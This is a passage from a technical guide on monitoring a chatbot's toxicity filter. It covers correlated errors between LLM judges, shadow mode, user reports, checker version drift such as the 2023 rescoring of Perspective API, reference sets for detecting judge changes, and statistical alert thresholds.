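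The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Two judges with that correlation would be equivalent to 1.4. The task wasn't toxicity detection, so a developer can't assume the same figure applies to a pair of toxicity checkers.

Choosing a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model that gives verdicts without prose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, so upgrading both checkers could make them less independent. Models from the same family are a particularly poor choice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own provider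 or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge makes the same mistake.

Agreement between checkers is therefore weak evidence that both are right. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, models that consistently make the same error leave no contradiction to detect. A better test is to run the second checker on delivered responses that people have found to be toxic. The share it flags is the sensitivity needed to measure the gate. In the example, this is 25%, although the checker catches 90% of all toxic drafts.

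### Separating measurement from blocking

Pinterest separates measurement from enforcement. It uses the enforcement models' scores to help choose which posts to sample, but a separate language model labels them, and those labels never trigger action against a post or a user. Dobi and colleagues say this keeps the estimates comparable when the enforcement thresholds change. The labelling model could still make the same mistakes as the enforcement models, so people check a random part of each day's sample.

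A developer can easily lose this separation later. If the measuring checker is better than the gate, using it to block responses makes sense, but the developer then needs another way to measure. Training the gate on the measuring checker's labels causes a similar problem, because the gate learns that checker's mistakes too.

### Shadow mode

Before launch, the developer can run the gate in shadow mode, where the checker reads every response and logs a verdict but the application delivers the response anyway. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode. In its example, a filter set to "high" would block text even when it has low confidence that the text is violent. The developer can see this in the log and choose a milder setting before the filter blocks any user's response.

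Real traffic can expose false alarms that tests miss. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for plausible but faulty output from an AI agent. The checker had raised no false alarms on four harmless test cases, but on its first production run, a rule against repeated boilerplate wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it the same day, and the checker flagged nothing in the 26-day trial that followed. The lack of flags is evidence against further false alarms, but it doesn't show that the checker would catch a real fault in production.

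For the assistant, one day in shadow mode would produce 1,179 flagged responses. Reading 500 of them would be enough to see that only about 15% are toxic and which harmless topics are flagged most often. But each day in shadow mode lets users see 180 toxic responses that the gate would have blocked. A developer can limit the harm by blocking threats and encouragement of self-harm from the start and using shadow mode only for milder categories.

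Shadow mode is also useful for testing a replacement after launch, as long as the new checker reads drafts before the current gate removes any. The second checker in the earlier example catches 90% of toxic drafts, the same as the gate. It would catch only 25% of the toxic responses that are delivered, because the gate has already removed most of those that the second checker can detect.

### What user reports add

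User reports can reveal kinds of abuse that every checker misses, but they are a poor basis for estimating the rate. Dobi and colleagues note that people often don't report harm, that some users don't report content they went looking for, and that rare violations produce too few reports to monitor. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

An assistant's developer is likely to receive even fewer reports per toxic response, because usually only one person sees each response. If users reported 5% of the toxic responses they received, the developer would get about one valid report a day. A redesigned report button could double that number without any change in toxicity. Each confirmed report still identifies a response that the gate missed, so the developer can add that response to the examples for testing a second checker. These examples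 will overrepresent abuse that users recognise and bother to report.

### What can change over time

The traffic, the generating model, the policy and the checker can all change after launch, and the blocked rate doesn't show which one has. Suppose it rises from 0.59% to 0.69%. The toxic rate before blocking may have roughly doubled, from 0.10% to 0.21%, so that about 42 toxic responses a day now reach users. Or the checker's false positive rate may have risen from 0.5% to 0.6%, with the number of toxic responses unchanged.

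A policy change can immediately change the toxic rate, even if the assistant's responses stay the same. For example, the rate falls if the developer decides to allow insults in fictional dialogue. Reviewers can measure the effect by relabelling an old sample under the new rules. Pinterest records the version of the policy, prompt and model used for each label, and periodically relabels old samples to keep its figures comparable.

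Changes in traffic are harder to handle because the checker's error rates depend on what people ask. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes adding a small correction layer around a safety classifier. The developer repairs the layer as traffic shifts and retrains the classifier only if the repair would need more labels than the budget allows.

### How Perspective's changes altered published results

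Perspective API is the best-documented case of a checker changing without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the openings in RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective had first scored by September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were improvements. For example, the score for one opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01.

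Although the checker's scoring improved, new results could no longer be compared with old ones. HELM, a public benchmark, tested language models as they came out and kept each model's original toxicity result. The benchmark was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored responses of its 37 models. Thirteen results changed, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on the same responses.

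Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. One study evaluated a method called UDDIA by taking the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations and averaging those scores across prompts. That average fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. The published comparison had used older scores for the competing methods, and when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods, UDDIA compared less favorably than before. They found no announcement from Perspective that explained the change in scores.

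### Pinned versions and reference sets

A developer can prevent some of these surprises by pinning the checker, or requesting a fixed version instead of the newest one. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a version dated September 26, 2024 alongside a name that always points to the latest model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the latest model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the company changed what the scores meant when it launched the current family of models, calibrating them to reflect the likelihood that a text belongs to a category. A threshold chosen for the older model could therefore block a different share of responses under the new one.

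If the provider eventually retires the pinned version, pinning only postpones the change. Before switching, the developer can run the new checker on old responses and compare its verdicts with the stored ones. On 100,000 old responses, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6% would produce about 100 extra flags. People need to read only the responses where the verdicts differ, which is far less work than labelling a new validation set.

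Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that what a developer should do after changing the checker depends on how the scores have changed. If the scores have shifted but still rank the responses in the same order, a new threshold can restore the old behaviour. If the order has changed, no threshold can, and the developer has to rescore the old samples. If most of the scores are now the same, the new checker isn't usable. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score, while still writing specific comments on each. The same model's scores still separated good code reviews from bad ones, so a developer should test a new checker on the application's own responses.

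Zhang and Yang could tell these cases apart with about 200 calls, but that is too few to measure a toxicity checker's false positive rate. A small reference set is more informative if the developer compares scores rather than verdicts and includes many borderline responses, but the results may exaggerate the effect on ordinary traffic. A new version of Gemma was clearly stricter than the old one on specially constructed examples, but the difference on ordinary proposals was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

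A fixed reference set can also detect unannounced changes. In Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), an LLM judge repeatedly rescores a set of human-labeled examples while scoring new responses. Because the examples stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When a stricter scoring prompt distorted the main results, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

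The method can't detect a drop in accuracy when the checker stays the same but the traffic becomes harder to classify. If the assistant starts discussing crime novels and false alarms increase, the reference scores won't change, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the assistant has become more toxic. Only fresh human labels can rule out this mistake.

### Setting alerts

An alert threshold has to allow for chance variation, especially if the developer checks the results often. Li tested a common method that compares recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, at a 5% significance level. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each check was another chance of an error. Li's alternative is a betting score, like the one for comparing prompts, that grows as evidence of a change accumulates and can be checked at any time.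 If the developer monitors a single toxicity score for both stricter and more lenient judging, raising an alarm when the betting score reaches 40 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%.

Pinterest compares seven-day averages and alerts an employee when the change exceeds a minimum for that policy. The minimum is the smallest change that the system would detect 80% of the time:

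smallest detectable relative change ≈ 0.76 × daily margin of error / rate

The detectable changes of 5% to 6.5% mentioned earlier are weekly changes in three policy areas. The smallest is in the area with the fewest labels, 10,000 a day, because the detectable change also depends on how common violations are and how well the scores predict them. The formula assumes that errors on different days are independent, so Dobi and colleagues check it against past fluctuations.

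The assistant's developer can't detect such small changes in the delivered toxic rate. About 140 toxic responses get through each week, and that number varies by chance. Even if people labelled every delivered response correctly, the rate would have to rise by about 37% before the developer could reliably detect the change by comparing two weeks. If people labelled 10,000 randomly chosen responses a day instead, the rate would have to triple.

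The blocked rate is a better early warning because the gate blocks more than 8,000 responses a week. Comparing two weeks can reveal a relative change of about 4% in the blocked rate, though clustering within conversations makes the comparison less sensitive than this. A rise in the toxic rate before the gate from 0.10% to 0.13% would cause a change of that size, but so would a slight rise in false alarms.

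When the alert goes off, the developer can use the reference set to see whether the checker has changed, then have people label new samples of blocked and delivered responses. If a change in the checker caused the alert, the figures already published for the affected days also need correcting. Pinterest does this by remeasuring its labeller's error rates and recalculating the figures for those days.
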